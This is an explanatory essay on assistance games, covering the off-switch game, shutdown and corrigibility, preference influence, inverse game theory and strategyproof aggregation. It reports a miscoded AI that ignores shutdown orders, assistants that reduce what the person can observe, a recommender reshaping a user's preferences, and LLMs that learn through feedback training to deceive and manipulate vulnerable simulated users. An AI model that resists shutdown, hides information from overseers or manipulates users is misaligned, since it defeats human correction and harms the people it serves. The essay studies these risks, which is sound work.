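Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep intelligent machines under control by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A common worry is that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to examine whether uncertainty about the person's preferences removes that reason.

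The AI moves first. It can act at once without consulting the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the person what it plans to do and wait, and she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
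- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the action exactly when it is bad.

An AI trying to maximise her reward therefore leaves the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell's team proved that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. The switch gives the AI free information, which can't hurt if the AI uses it well.

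People do make mistakes, however. If she makes the wrong choice at a rate e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If she flipped a coin, waiting would be worth 1, halfway between acting and switching off. For the same reason, the argument gives an AI no incentive to expose itself to random power cuts.

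The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. More generally, if the AI assigns probability p, at least one half, to the action being good, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). The AI should therefore defer exactly when e is less than 1 − p, meaning that the person is less likely to be wrong than the AI is. This condition gets harder to meet as the AI learns. For example, with p at 0.95 and a person who errs one time in ten, acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5.

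If the AI's probabilities are right, the person is better off too when it stops deferring. Hadfield-Menell's team give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also use a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the person lets the action go ahead is

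1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where U is what the action is worth to her and β measures how error-prone she is. This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. With β at 5, she errs about 12 percent of the time when the stakes are 10 and about 2 percent of the time when they are 20. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and proves that the AI's choice depends on only five summary statistics.

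Designers who want a safer AI could make it less certain than the evidence warrants. It would then defer more but get less done, and in Hadfield-Menell's simulations this loss grew with the number of actions the AI could choose from. Asking may also take up the person's time. In the example with a person who makes no errors, the AI should stop asking if each question lowers her payoff by more than 4.

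More recent models relax some of these assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person who reasons imperfectly and loses some utility by sending messages. The AI still leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many rounds. There, the AI asks because of rewards it has learned rather than uncertainty about what the person wants.

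### What if the AI's model is wrong?

The argument for deferring uses the AI's own probabilities. Suppose the true chance that the action is good is 0.6, but the AI puts it at 0.99, and the person errs 5 percent of the time. The AI calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.5.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a starker example, involving a programming error. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of a minus, in which case the AI values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so the faulty AI prefers the risky action regardless of what the person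 tells it.

In 5 percent of cases, the AI is faulty and θ is 1. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases together could add to it. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects a higher payoff from carrying on, even if it understands the instruction perfectly.

Carey's alternative is to hard-code the AI to shut down when told to. In his example, the person can then tell the AI to take the safe action and shut it down if it takes the risky one, which brings the expected reward to 0.9. This works only if the AI can't avoid situations in which the person can give the order, because the faulty AI will avoid them if it can. If the AI is instead rewarded for shutting down, a large enough reward makes even a correctly programmed AI shut down instead of working. If the rewards for shutting down and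 carrying on are exactly equal, a trivial advantage from avoiding the shutdown button is enough to make the AI avoid it.

A defender of the off-switch argument can reply that the faulty AI was uncertain about the wrong thing. If it had given some probability to an error in its own reward function, the person's instruction would have been evidence of one. Carey answers that the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and nobody knows how to compute with that much uncertainty. *Human Control* (2023) offers a more limited defence, proving that an AI playing an assistance game shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the person doesn't ask for a shutdown when carrying on would be better, and that the AI knows what the person has observed.

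Carey's objection seems right as an argument against making uncertainty the only safeguard. An off switch is there in case the designers got something wrong, and that could include the reward model that gives the AI its reason to respect the switch. But obeying every shutdown request has drawbacks too, as the toddler example shows. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right shutdown behaviour depends on the circumstances, and doesn't treat it as a fault if an AI encourages people to shut it down when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

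### Who should decide when each knows something different?

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the off-switch game's assumption that the person knows everything that matters. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has code to do this and knows whether the code is legacy (written for version 1.0) or modern (written for version 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

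| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person has to decide without knowing what code she is approving. On version 1.0 she expects to lose 1 if she approves, so she says no. On version 2.0 she expects to gain 2, so she says yes. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

The person and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits for her decision only when it has modern code. Legacy code gains 3 or loses 1, depending on the version, and the person lets modern code run only on version 2.0, where it gains 5. Their average payoff rises to 1.75. So even when the person is perfectly rational and the AI shares her goal, the best strategy sometimes has the AI act without giving her a chance to switch it off.

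If the AI could tell her which code it had, she would run only compatible code, and the average would be 2. Garber's team prove that if either player knows everything the other knows, or can be told it, that player can safely make the decision alone. When neither player can learn everything the other knows, the results are less intuitive. In some games, giving the person more information or the AI less makes the AI defer less often under the best strategies. Allowing limited communication can have the same effect. More information never lowers the expected reward, so getting the best result on average can conflict with keeping the person in control.

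The AI may also influence how much the person knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies assistants that take actions that give the person less information about the situation than another available action would. According to Garber's team, partial observability can give an assistant a reason to do this even though it shares the person's goal. This is more worrying than the file-deletion example for someone who relies on the off switch, because she may not know that there is anything to switch off.

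### An assistant that helps build houses

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with around ten possible values of θ. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In this game, a person and an AI assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see a blueprint of the finished house. Both receive a reward of 1 each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and −1 each time either does so incorrectly.

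The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It learned to build houses when it knew the blueprint but was nearly useless as an assistant. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best of several improved versions built only about 7 percent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates working out what the person wants from deciding how to help. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts the person's next action. The system then plans by simulating many possible continuations, as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go. With the same simulated person, it built 27 percent of the house and reduced the blocks she had to place or break from 200 to 158.

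This approach needs a model of how people build. Laidlaw's team recorded five people over 18 building sessions, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions. In three minutes, models that assumed people act almost optimally finished about 80 percent of a house, while real people finished 25 percent. Assistants trained with those models did worst. The team chose a model that combined imitation of the recorded players with some planning, and it built about as fast as real people. AssistanceZero learns a best response to how people actually build, which is a practical answer to the worry that people don't play the equilibrium.

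They then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained the way developers train language models. One imitated what the person would probably do next, like a program that autocompletes code. Another was further trained to imitate the experienced human helper. Sixteen participants each built the same house several times, alone and with different assistants, in random order and without knowing which assistant they had.

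| Assistant | Actions by simulated person | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness rating by participants (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% | Not tested |
| Imitates human helper | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often removed the others too. It did this without being programmed to, because it treats the person's actions as evidence about the blueprint.

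The study had only sixteen participants, and Laidlaw's team did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to single moves in a building game. The blueprint also gave every participant a complete and unchanging goal, which people seldom have outside a video game.

Laidlaw's team suggests training chatbots in the same way. The messages would be the actions. A language model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, and another model that knew the task would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions when a request is unclear. It would gain nothing from fooling the user, because its reward would depend on completing the task and not on the user's rating.

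### What if the AI can change what the person wants?

All these games keep θ fixed, so the AI only has to discover the person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes what happens when the AI's actions can change θ. In one example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates them at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But that exposure makes him love them, so each later one scores +100. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, converting him gives a higher total from the third round onwards.

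Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, as long as he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he was already a believer when the system first learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever recovered. Following original preferences can also be self-defeating. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

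The eight definitions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| What the AI maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | It pays to make her easier to satisfy. |
| Satisfaction by her final preferences | Objections from her earlier selves count for nothing. |
| Satisfaction by her initial preferences | She can't change her mind, and Derek becomes a miserable poet. |
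| Satisfaction by the preferences she would have had without the AI | It can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly. |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how her preferences would have developed | Doing nothing is often the only option left. |
| Satisfaction in the next moment only | Clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan ahead. |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still push her away from that set. |
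| Improvement by the standards of every set of preferences she could come to have | Doing nothing is often the only option left. |

Useful assistance also changes people. A tutor or therapist who left their clients' preferences as they would have been without help would often be failing at the job. A rule that protects Bob from the recommendation system therefore tends to rule out the therapist too, unless it has some way to distinguish the two. The payoffs alone aren't enough to distinguish them. If the system introduced Bob to exercise instead of conspiracy theories, the payoffs could be identical, but many people would approve.

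Shortening the AI's planning horizon helps only with some kinds of influence. A system that looks one round ahead has no reason to convert Bob, because it counts only the initial loss. But it has a reason to show clickbait, which wins a click now and loses the user's trust later. A system that looks further ahead avoids the clickbait but may gain by converting Bob.

Carroll's team argue that standard training from human feedback resembles the second row of the table, because annotators judge an answer after it has had its effect on them. Flattery, a confident tone or leaving out awkward facts can win approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When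 only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to pick them out and behaved well with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to spot in an average across users. Using another model to filter out bad answers during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

Because the users were simulated, these results show what the training rewards, not how often real people are fooled. They also concern ratings more than lasting changes in what people want. An assistance game deals with the ratings problem in principle, since the AI's payoff depends on θ and not on what the person says about it. It doesn't resolve Bob's case, because once the AI can change θ, the designers have to decide which θ the shared reward uses. Every row of the table is a possible choice.

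## Can preferences be inferred from watching agents play against each other?

An assistance game contains one unknown set of preferences, and both players try to satisfy it. But two drivers who meet at a junction each have their own preferences, so an AI watching them has to learn both sets. It can't study the drivers one at a time, because what each does depends partly on what the other wants.

### Other drivers are not part of the road

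Inverse reinforcement learning for a single person treats everyone else as part of her environment, behaving the same way whatever she does. In Chicken, for example, if only Column comes to dread a crash more, Row swerves more often in the new mixed equilibrium, while Column still swerves half the time. A learner that treats Column as part of the environment wrongly infers that Row has become more cautious, even though her preferences haven't changed.

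Such a learner also makes wrong predictions when someone changes strategy. While Column swerves half the time, Row gets 0.75 on average whether she swerves or drives on. A learner that expects him to keep doing this predicts 0.75 for any strategy she might adopt, even if it knows her payoffs perfectly. But if she drives on every time and Column notices, his best response is to swerve every time, and she gets 1.5. If she swerves every time, he drives on and she gets 0.5.

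### Which payoffs fit?

In inverse game theory, an observer sees the actions that all the players took and looks for the utility functions that would make those actions an equilibrium. The observer knows what each player could have done, but not how much each player valued the outcomes.

Suppose Row chooses between top and bottom, and Column chooses between left and right. Over many rounds, Row sometimes plays top and sometimes bottom, and Column plays left one third of the time. Row's payoffs are unknown, and we label them a, b, c and d.

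| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | a | b |
| Row plays bottom | c | d |

If this is a Nash equilibrium, Row must be indifferent between top and bottom, so a/3 + 2b/3 must equal c/3 + 2d/3, which simplifies to

a − c = 2(d − b).

Very different people satisfy this equation. Say that Row matches Column when the outcome is top left or bottom right.

| What Row wants | a | b | c | d |
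|---|---|---|---|---|
| To match Column | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| To match Column, and for him to play right | 2 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| To mismatch Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Nothing in particular | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Row's favourite outcome is top left if she only wants to match Column, but bottom right if she also gets an extra 5 whenever he plays right. Her behaviour can't reveal which is true, because only Column controls whether she gets the extra 5. But the difference would matter a great deal to an agent negotiating for her. If she only wants to match, the agent should ask Column to play left every time, which is worth 2 to her instead of 1. If she also gets the extra 5, it should ask him to play right, which is worth 6 instead of 2.

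Row's own mix doesn't appear in the equation. If she plays top three quarters of the time, we learn about Column's payoffs instead. He must be indifferent between left and right, so his payoffs e and f in the top row and g and h in the bottom row must satisfy 3(e − f) = h − g. To infer Row's preferences from a mixed equilibrium, we therefore have to watch Column. If Row always plays top, we learn even less about her preferences, only that a + 2b is at least c + 2d.

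Researchers call this the identifiability problem, and the earliest work dealt with it by assuming more about the game. In *Computational Rationalization* (2011), Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell assumed that payoffs follow a known formula with a few unknown numbers. They also replaced Nash equilibrium with correlated equilibrium, in which players may act on signals, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring them. Their method finds all the payoffs of this form that fit the observed play and predicts the most random equilibrium consistent with those payoffs.

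Vladimir Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers introduced the name in *Inverse Game Theory* (2015), which covers games too large to write out as a table. They showed that finding payoffs that explain a correlated equilibrium is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the games grow. If the observer knows that the game has a suitable structure, the task reduces to linear or convex conditions that a computer can solve quickly.

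### How much watching is enough?

In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) asked how many observations it takes to estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit the players' behavior. They assume two players with n actions each, payoffs between −1 and 1, and strategies that stay fixed from round to round. Their procedure counts how often each player takes each action, treats these frequencies as the true strategies, and returns every pair of payoff tables for which those strategies form an equilibrium. The estimate is accurate to within ε if every pair of tables in either the true or the estimated set has a counterpart in the other set whose entries all differ from it by at most ε.

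If the players are in an exact equilibrium, no fixed number of observations is always enough to tell which payoffs fit their play. Suppose Column always plays left, so Row gets a from playing top and c from playing bottom. If Row always plays bottom, c must be at least a. If she plays top once in a million rounds on average, she must be indifferent between the two, so c must equal a. Payoffs of c = 1 and a = −1 fit the first Row and are far from fitting the second, but an observer could watch thousands of rounds without being able to tell the two Rows apart.

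Barbara's team therefore assume that players use each action either never or with at least some minimum probability. The observer then needs enough rounds to see every action that the players use, plus a number that grows in proportion to

(n + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where δ is the acceptable chance of getting the set wrong. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an action that a player uses 1 percent of the time, for example, she needs about 300 rounds.

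The minimum probability becomes unnecessary if the observer asks only for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than some amount α by changing strategy. The number of observations then grows in proportion to (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α), as long as ε is small. Halving the error ε takes four times as many observations, and halving α takes twice as many. Barbara and colleagues prove that no other method could use substantially fewer observations in the worst case. They ran no experiments, and they leave players who are still learning the game to future work.

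More rounds let the observer estimate the set more accurately, but they don't make it smaller. All four Rows in the table above would still be in it after a billion rounds.

### What narrows the answer

The observer can learn more by watching the same players in games that differ in a known way. Suppose someone pays Row an extra 1 whenever the outcome is top left. Let k be d − b, so that a − c is 2k. With the bonus, Row is indifferent when Column plays left with probability k/(3k + 1). If Column now plays left a quarter of the time, k must be 1. This rules out the Row who wants to mismatch, since Column would then play left half the time. It also rules out the Row who doesn't care, who would always play top for the chance of a bonus. It also fixes the scale of Row's payoffs, because if Row's original payoffs were all ten times larger, Column would play left about 32 percent of the time.

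We still can't tell from the bonus whether Row likes Column to play right. For that, we have to see what she does when she can influence him. Suppose Column also wants to match, and Row moves first while he watches. He answers top with left and bottom with right, so Row is choosing between top left and bottom right. She picks top if she only wants to match and bottom if she has the extra 5.

Knowing what the payoffs depend on can replace further observations. If the observer knows that a mismatch is worth 0 to Row, then b and c are both 0, the original equation becomes a = 2d, and only the scale remains unknown. As with a single person, a wrong assumption can still fit the observed play perfectly.

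### Why mistakes help

A player who always chooses A over B doesn't reveal whether A is slightly better for her or enormously better. Mistakes can reveal this if, as in one version of the off-switch game, people make fewer of them when more is at stake. In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built this idea into a model of games called quantal response, in which a player chooses action j with probability

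P(j) = exp(λUⱼ) / (exp(λU₁) + … + exp(λUₙ)),

where Uⱼ is the expected payoff of action j and λ measures how reliably she picks the better action. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and as λ grows she comes closer to always playing a best response.

An observer can use the formula to infer payoffs from choice frequencies. If λ is 8 and a player chooses A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, then her payoff from A exceeds her payoff from B by ln(0.8/0.2)/8, or about 0.17.

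In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2022) used this to learn payoffs in games where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. For example, an online shop is the leader when it sets prices and watches what customers buy. They give an example in which the follower's mistakes matter a great deal to the leader. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
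|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Leader plays bottom | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

B is always better for the follower, so a leader who expects perfect play chooses bottom and expects to get 1.1. But the follower loses only 0.1 by choosing A. With λ at 8, he chooses A about 31 percent of the time, so bottom is worth about −30 to the leader and top about 32. A perfectly rational follower would never choose A, and the leader could not learn how close the follower was to choosing it.

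The leader in this model can choose which strategies to try out, which makes her queries a kind of experiment. Wu's team proved that if she has m actions and can see the follower's exact probabilities, m well-chosen strategies are enough to recover his payoffs, however many actions he has. The one thing she can't recover is how much he likes each of her actions regardless of what he does, which is the same gap as the extra 5 in Row's payoffs. If she sees only one response at a time, the number of queries she needs grows in proportion to

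m · log(mn/δ) / (ρε²),

where n is the number of the follower's actions and ρ is the smallest probability with which he plays any of them. With perfectly rational followers, earlier methods could need exponentially many queries in the worst case.

In simulated games with ten actions each, trying ten strategies many times worked better than trying between 100 and 10,000 strategies a few times each. Learning slowed down when the follower became almost perfectly rational, as the theory predicts. Some of the tests used ten million queries, which is more than most real leaders could make. A follower who realised what the leader was doing might also give misleading answers, which the model doesn't allow for.

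Wu and colleagues also take λ as given, citing experiments with people that put it between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The assumed value matters because choices reveal only λ multiplied by the payoff difference, so a careless person with a lot at stake can behave exactly like a careful person with little at stake. If the player who chose A 80 percent of the time had a λ of 4, A would be worth 0.35 more to her than B instead of 0.17.

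### Larger games and repeated encounters

Real encounters often last many rounds, and each action changes the situation in the next round. Researchers use multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer every player's rewards from records of such play. In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) developed algorithms for both many-round and one-round games. They assume that the payoffs follow a known formula with unknown parameters, θ.

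Their method sets two programs against each other. One proposes values for θ, and the other looks for ways in which the players could have done better if θ were right. The score is the total that the players could have gained by each changing strategy alone:

Σᵢ [Uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ; θ) − Uᵢ(x; θ)],

where x is the observed play and yᵢ is the best alternative that the second program can find for player i. The first program tries to make this total small. If it reaches zero, the observed play is a Nash equilibrium under θ.

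Finding an equilibrium from known payoffs can be very hard, but Goktas and colleagues show that inferring payoffs from observed play is often easier. When the observed play is held fixed, the first program's problem has no misleading local solutions in a large class of games, and the algorithm gets close to a correct answer in a reasonable number of steps. For games of many rounds, they also need a simulator that can calculate how small changes in behaviour affect rewards. The guarantee is weaker when the observer has only samples of play and must also work out the players' strategies. The algorithm may then settle on an answer that isn't the best one, even though small adjustments can't improve it.

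To test whether the algorithm recovers the true parameters, the researchers generated 500 artificial games of each of several kinds. Three kinds were markets that differed in what buyers want. Linear buyers treat goods as substitutes, Leontief buyers want them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and Cobb-Douglas buyers spend a fixed share of their budget on each good. The table shows how often the algorithm succeeded.

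| Unknown parameters | Linear | Leontief | Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | 100% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Budgets and tastes | 12% | 1% | 99.6% |

In the linear markets with unknown tastes, the algorithm inferred the wrong preferences 88 percent of the time, but the preferences it inferred still explained the play almost perfectly. Under them, the buyers and sellers could have gained only 0.012 on average by acting differently. A likely reason is that linear buyers spend their money on whatever offers the best value, so their purchases show which goods were the best value but not by how much. Cobb-Douglas buyers, by contrast, reveal their tastes in how they divide their budgets.

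Goktas's team also modelled the Spanish electricity market as a game between resellers, who set prices, and consumers, who choose how much to buy today and how much to order for tomorrow. They fitted the model to hourly prices and total demand, and its price predictions had half the squared error of ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. The final models' training data (2015 to 2018) and test data (2018 to 2020) share a year, which makes the comparison less reliable. Even without that overlap, a test of price predictions wouldn't show whether the model represented the consumers' preferences correctly, as the linear markets demonstrate.

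### When the players are not quite in equilibrium

Observed play seldom fits any equilibrium exactly, because of measurement errors and small mistakes. A common older method chooses the parameters that minimize how much each player could have gained by slightly changing their action. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) shows that, with noisy data, this method can infer payoffs that barely depend on what the players do. This is a milder form of the problem with the table of zeros, which fits any observed play because no action changes anyone's payoff.

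Feik's team propose an alternative that adds up how much each player could have gained by switching to a best response, much as Goktas and colleagues do, and averages the total over all observations. Doubling all the payoffs would double this measure without changing anyone's behaviour, so the method has to fix the scale of the payoffs in advance. The team prove that reducing the measure to zero also reduces the prediction error to zero in games with a single equilibrium, under a further condition on the shape of the payoffs.

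Feik and colleagues tested both methods on 50 simulated economies in which 20 firms decide how much to sell in seven markets. Demand varied between observations, so the firms played a series of related games. With accurate data, both methods predicted the firms' behaviour in new conditions almost perfectly. Once the noise exceeded about 5 percent of the size of the firms' output, the older method's errors rose sharply, while the new method's grew slowly. Giving the older method a larger amount of noisy data made it less accurate. The new method loses its advantage when payoffs rise or fall in a straight line with a player's own action, because the two measures are then identical. Feik and colleagues also warn that the inferred parameters can be wrong even when the predictions are perfect.

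### When the assumed equilibrium is wrong

Even without noise, an observer can infer the wrong payoffs if she assumes the wrong kind of equilibrium. Suppose the two drivers in Chicken obey a traffic light that stops each of them half the time and lets the other through. An observer who doesn't know about the light sees each driver swerve in half of their encounters. She knows every payoff except that of a crash, and assumes that the drivers randomise independently. She therefore concludes that a crash is worth exactly 0 to Row, since only that value would make Row indifferent between swerving and driving straight. But obeying the light is an equilibrium for any crash value below 0.5, including −1,000. The observer could discover her mistake by recording both drivers' actions in each encounter, because her model predicts crashes in a quarter of encounters and there are none.

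*Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) compares methods that make different assumptions about how drivers coordinate. In the games, two drivers approach a junction and each decides whether to wait or go. Payoffs depend on known features, such as how soon each driver will reach the junction and how close they would come to colliding. The methods estimate the weight of each feature.

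Two of the methods assume a correlated equilibrium. The older one, from 2013, looks for weights that make the observed frequencies approximately such an equilibrium. In these small games, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of at most five basic ones, so the new method searches for the weights and the mixture that make the data most probable. The third method assumes that each driver responds to what the other did last time, with quantal-response mistakes, until the frequencies settle. In the long run this makes the two drivers' choices independent, so the method can't represent coordination by a traffic light.

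| Data | Measure | Older correlated method | New correlated method | Noisy-response method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 choices from a correlated equilibrium of Chicken | Average error in weights | 0.126 | 0.084 | 0.131 |
| 2,000 choices from a correlated equilibrium of the junction game | Average error in weights | 0.111 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| 500 simulated encounters with private signals | Correct predictions | 41.8% | 86.4% | Not reported |
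| 500 simulated encounters without signals | Correct predictions | Not reported | Not reported | 72.6% |

The new correlated method did best when the data came from the kind of equilibrium it assumes. When drivers had no signals, Aguirre Salazar's team found that both correlated methods fitted poorly, and they reported an accuracy figure only for the noisy-response method. This supports the conclusion that a method works best when its assumptions are true. That is less useful for choosing a method at a real junction, where the observer isn't told whether drivers are following signals such as a nod or a flash of the headlights. All the drivers in the study were simulated.

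Getting both the payoffs and the kind of equilibrium right may still not be enough for training new agents, which is the usual purpose of multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning. Barbara and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Freihaut and Ramponi that agents trained to an equilibrium of the learned game can do arbitrarily badly in the real one. For example, two people walking towards each other on a narrow pavement both want to avoid a collision, and they succeed if both keep left or both keep right. A robot with perfectly accurate payoffs could learn to keep left and then collide with people in a town where everyone keeps right.

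The problem disappears if the game has only one equilibrium. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition on the players' costs that guarantees exactly one equilibrium when everyone makes quantal-response mistakes. Games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss meet the condition, but the pavement game does not. Yu's team mainly use the condition to design tolls and subsidies that steer players towards a single outcome. A robot that can't change people's incentives on the pavement needs to learn which side they walk on as well as what they want.

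## When will people report their preferences honestly to a shared AI?

Ana, Ben and Cleo share an AI assistant with a setting from 0 to 10 for how detailed its answers are. Ana wants it at 2, Ben at 4 and Cleo at 9. The assistant asks each of them for a number and uses the mean, which is 5 if they all answer honestly. If Cleo says 10 instead of 9, the mean rises to 5.33, closer to what she wants. She would gain nothing by misleading the assistant if she had it to herself. But a shared assistant has to compromise, and each of them wants the compromise to be nearer their own number.

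Ana and Ben can misreport too. If Ana reports 0 to pull the mean down and Cleo stays at 10, Ben can get exactly the 4 he wants by reporting 2. These reports form a Nash equilibrium, although all three are false. In *The Battling Influencers Game*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) proved that this pattern holds generally when an AI averages what people tell it. If everyone wants something different, at most one person in an equilibrium gives a report that isn't the most extreme available, and that person gets exactly what they want. Anyone who could still adjust their report would do so until the average matched what they wanted, and the average can't match two different preferences at once.

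If the assistant uses the median (the middle number) instead, the setting is 4 and nobody gains by lying. Cleo can report anything above 4 without changing the result, and a report below 4 would only lower it. Ana, similarly, could only raise it, and Ben already has what he wants.

A procedure is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. In symbols, let f be the procedure, θᵢ what person i really wants and rᵢ any other report. Then

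Uᵢ(f(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) ≥ Uᵢ(f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ))

for every person i and all possible reports r₋ᵢ by the others. This is a stronger condition than equilibrium, in which honesty only has to be a best response to what the others actually do. Under a strategyproof procedure, Cleo doesn't need to guess what Ana and Ben will say.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use a 1990 result to show the difference another way. Once the others have reported, each person has a menu of outcomes they could bring about with their own report. A procedure is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always gets each person the outcome they like best on their menu. Under the median, Cleo's menu runs from 2 to 4, and honesty gets her 4, the best outcome for her. Under the mean, it runs from 2 to 5.33, and honesty gets her only 5, although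 she would prefer 5.33.

### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that procedures like the median are rare. His theorem covers any procedure in which people do something (vote, name a number, demonstrate a task) and an outcome follows. Suppose that:

- people may rank the possible outcomes in any way at all;
- at least three different outcomes can result;
- chance plays no part;
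- everyone always has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do.

Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a rule chooses among three or more possible outcomes without using chance, and nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever those preferences are, then one participant is a dictator, who can bring about any of the outcomes alone. Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the same for voting rules in 1975. With only two outcomes, a majority vote avoids the problem, because nobody gains by voting for the option they like less.

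The median is an exception because the preferences Ana, Ben and Cleo can have are restricted. Each has a favourite setting and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction, which economists call single-peaked preferences. Suppose instead that Cleo likes thorough answers best but would rather have one-line answers than something in between, so she prefers 2 to 4. By reporting 2, she moves the median from 4 to 2 and gains by lying.

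Letting the procedure use chance helps only a little. Gibbard showed in 1978 that, under a technical condition that excludes some unusual cases, a strategyproof procedure must then be a lottery over procedures that either let one person choose or can produce only two outcomes. The simplest example is random dictatorship, in which the assistant picks one of the three people at random and uses their number. Nobody has a reason to lie, but Ana has to accept a setting of 9 a third of the time.

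### When people have to live with their own lies

The assistant in this example asks people what they want, but many AI systems learn by watching what people do. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to an AI that serves several people and tries to maximise some combination of their rewards, such as the sum. The people first do the task themselves, and then the AI acts. A demonstration can serve as a vote, so Gibbard's theorem applies too.

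Standard inverse reinforcement learning is as easy to manipulate as the mean. One common approach pools everyone's demonstrations and matches their averages, as in the example of drivers' routes. Someone who wants those averages to match their own ideal can multiply the ideal by the number of people, subtract what the others did, and demonstrate the result. For Cleo's setting this gives 3 × 9 − 2 − 4 = 21, which is off the scale, so she chooses the highest value allowed. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up subtitled *Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, showed that a computer can quickly do the equivalent calculation for whole demonstrations. A system therefore can't rely on manipulation being too hard to work out.

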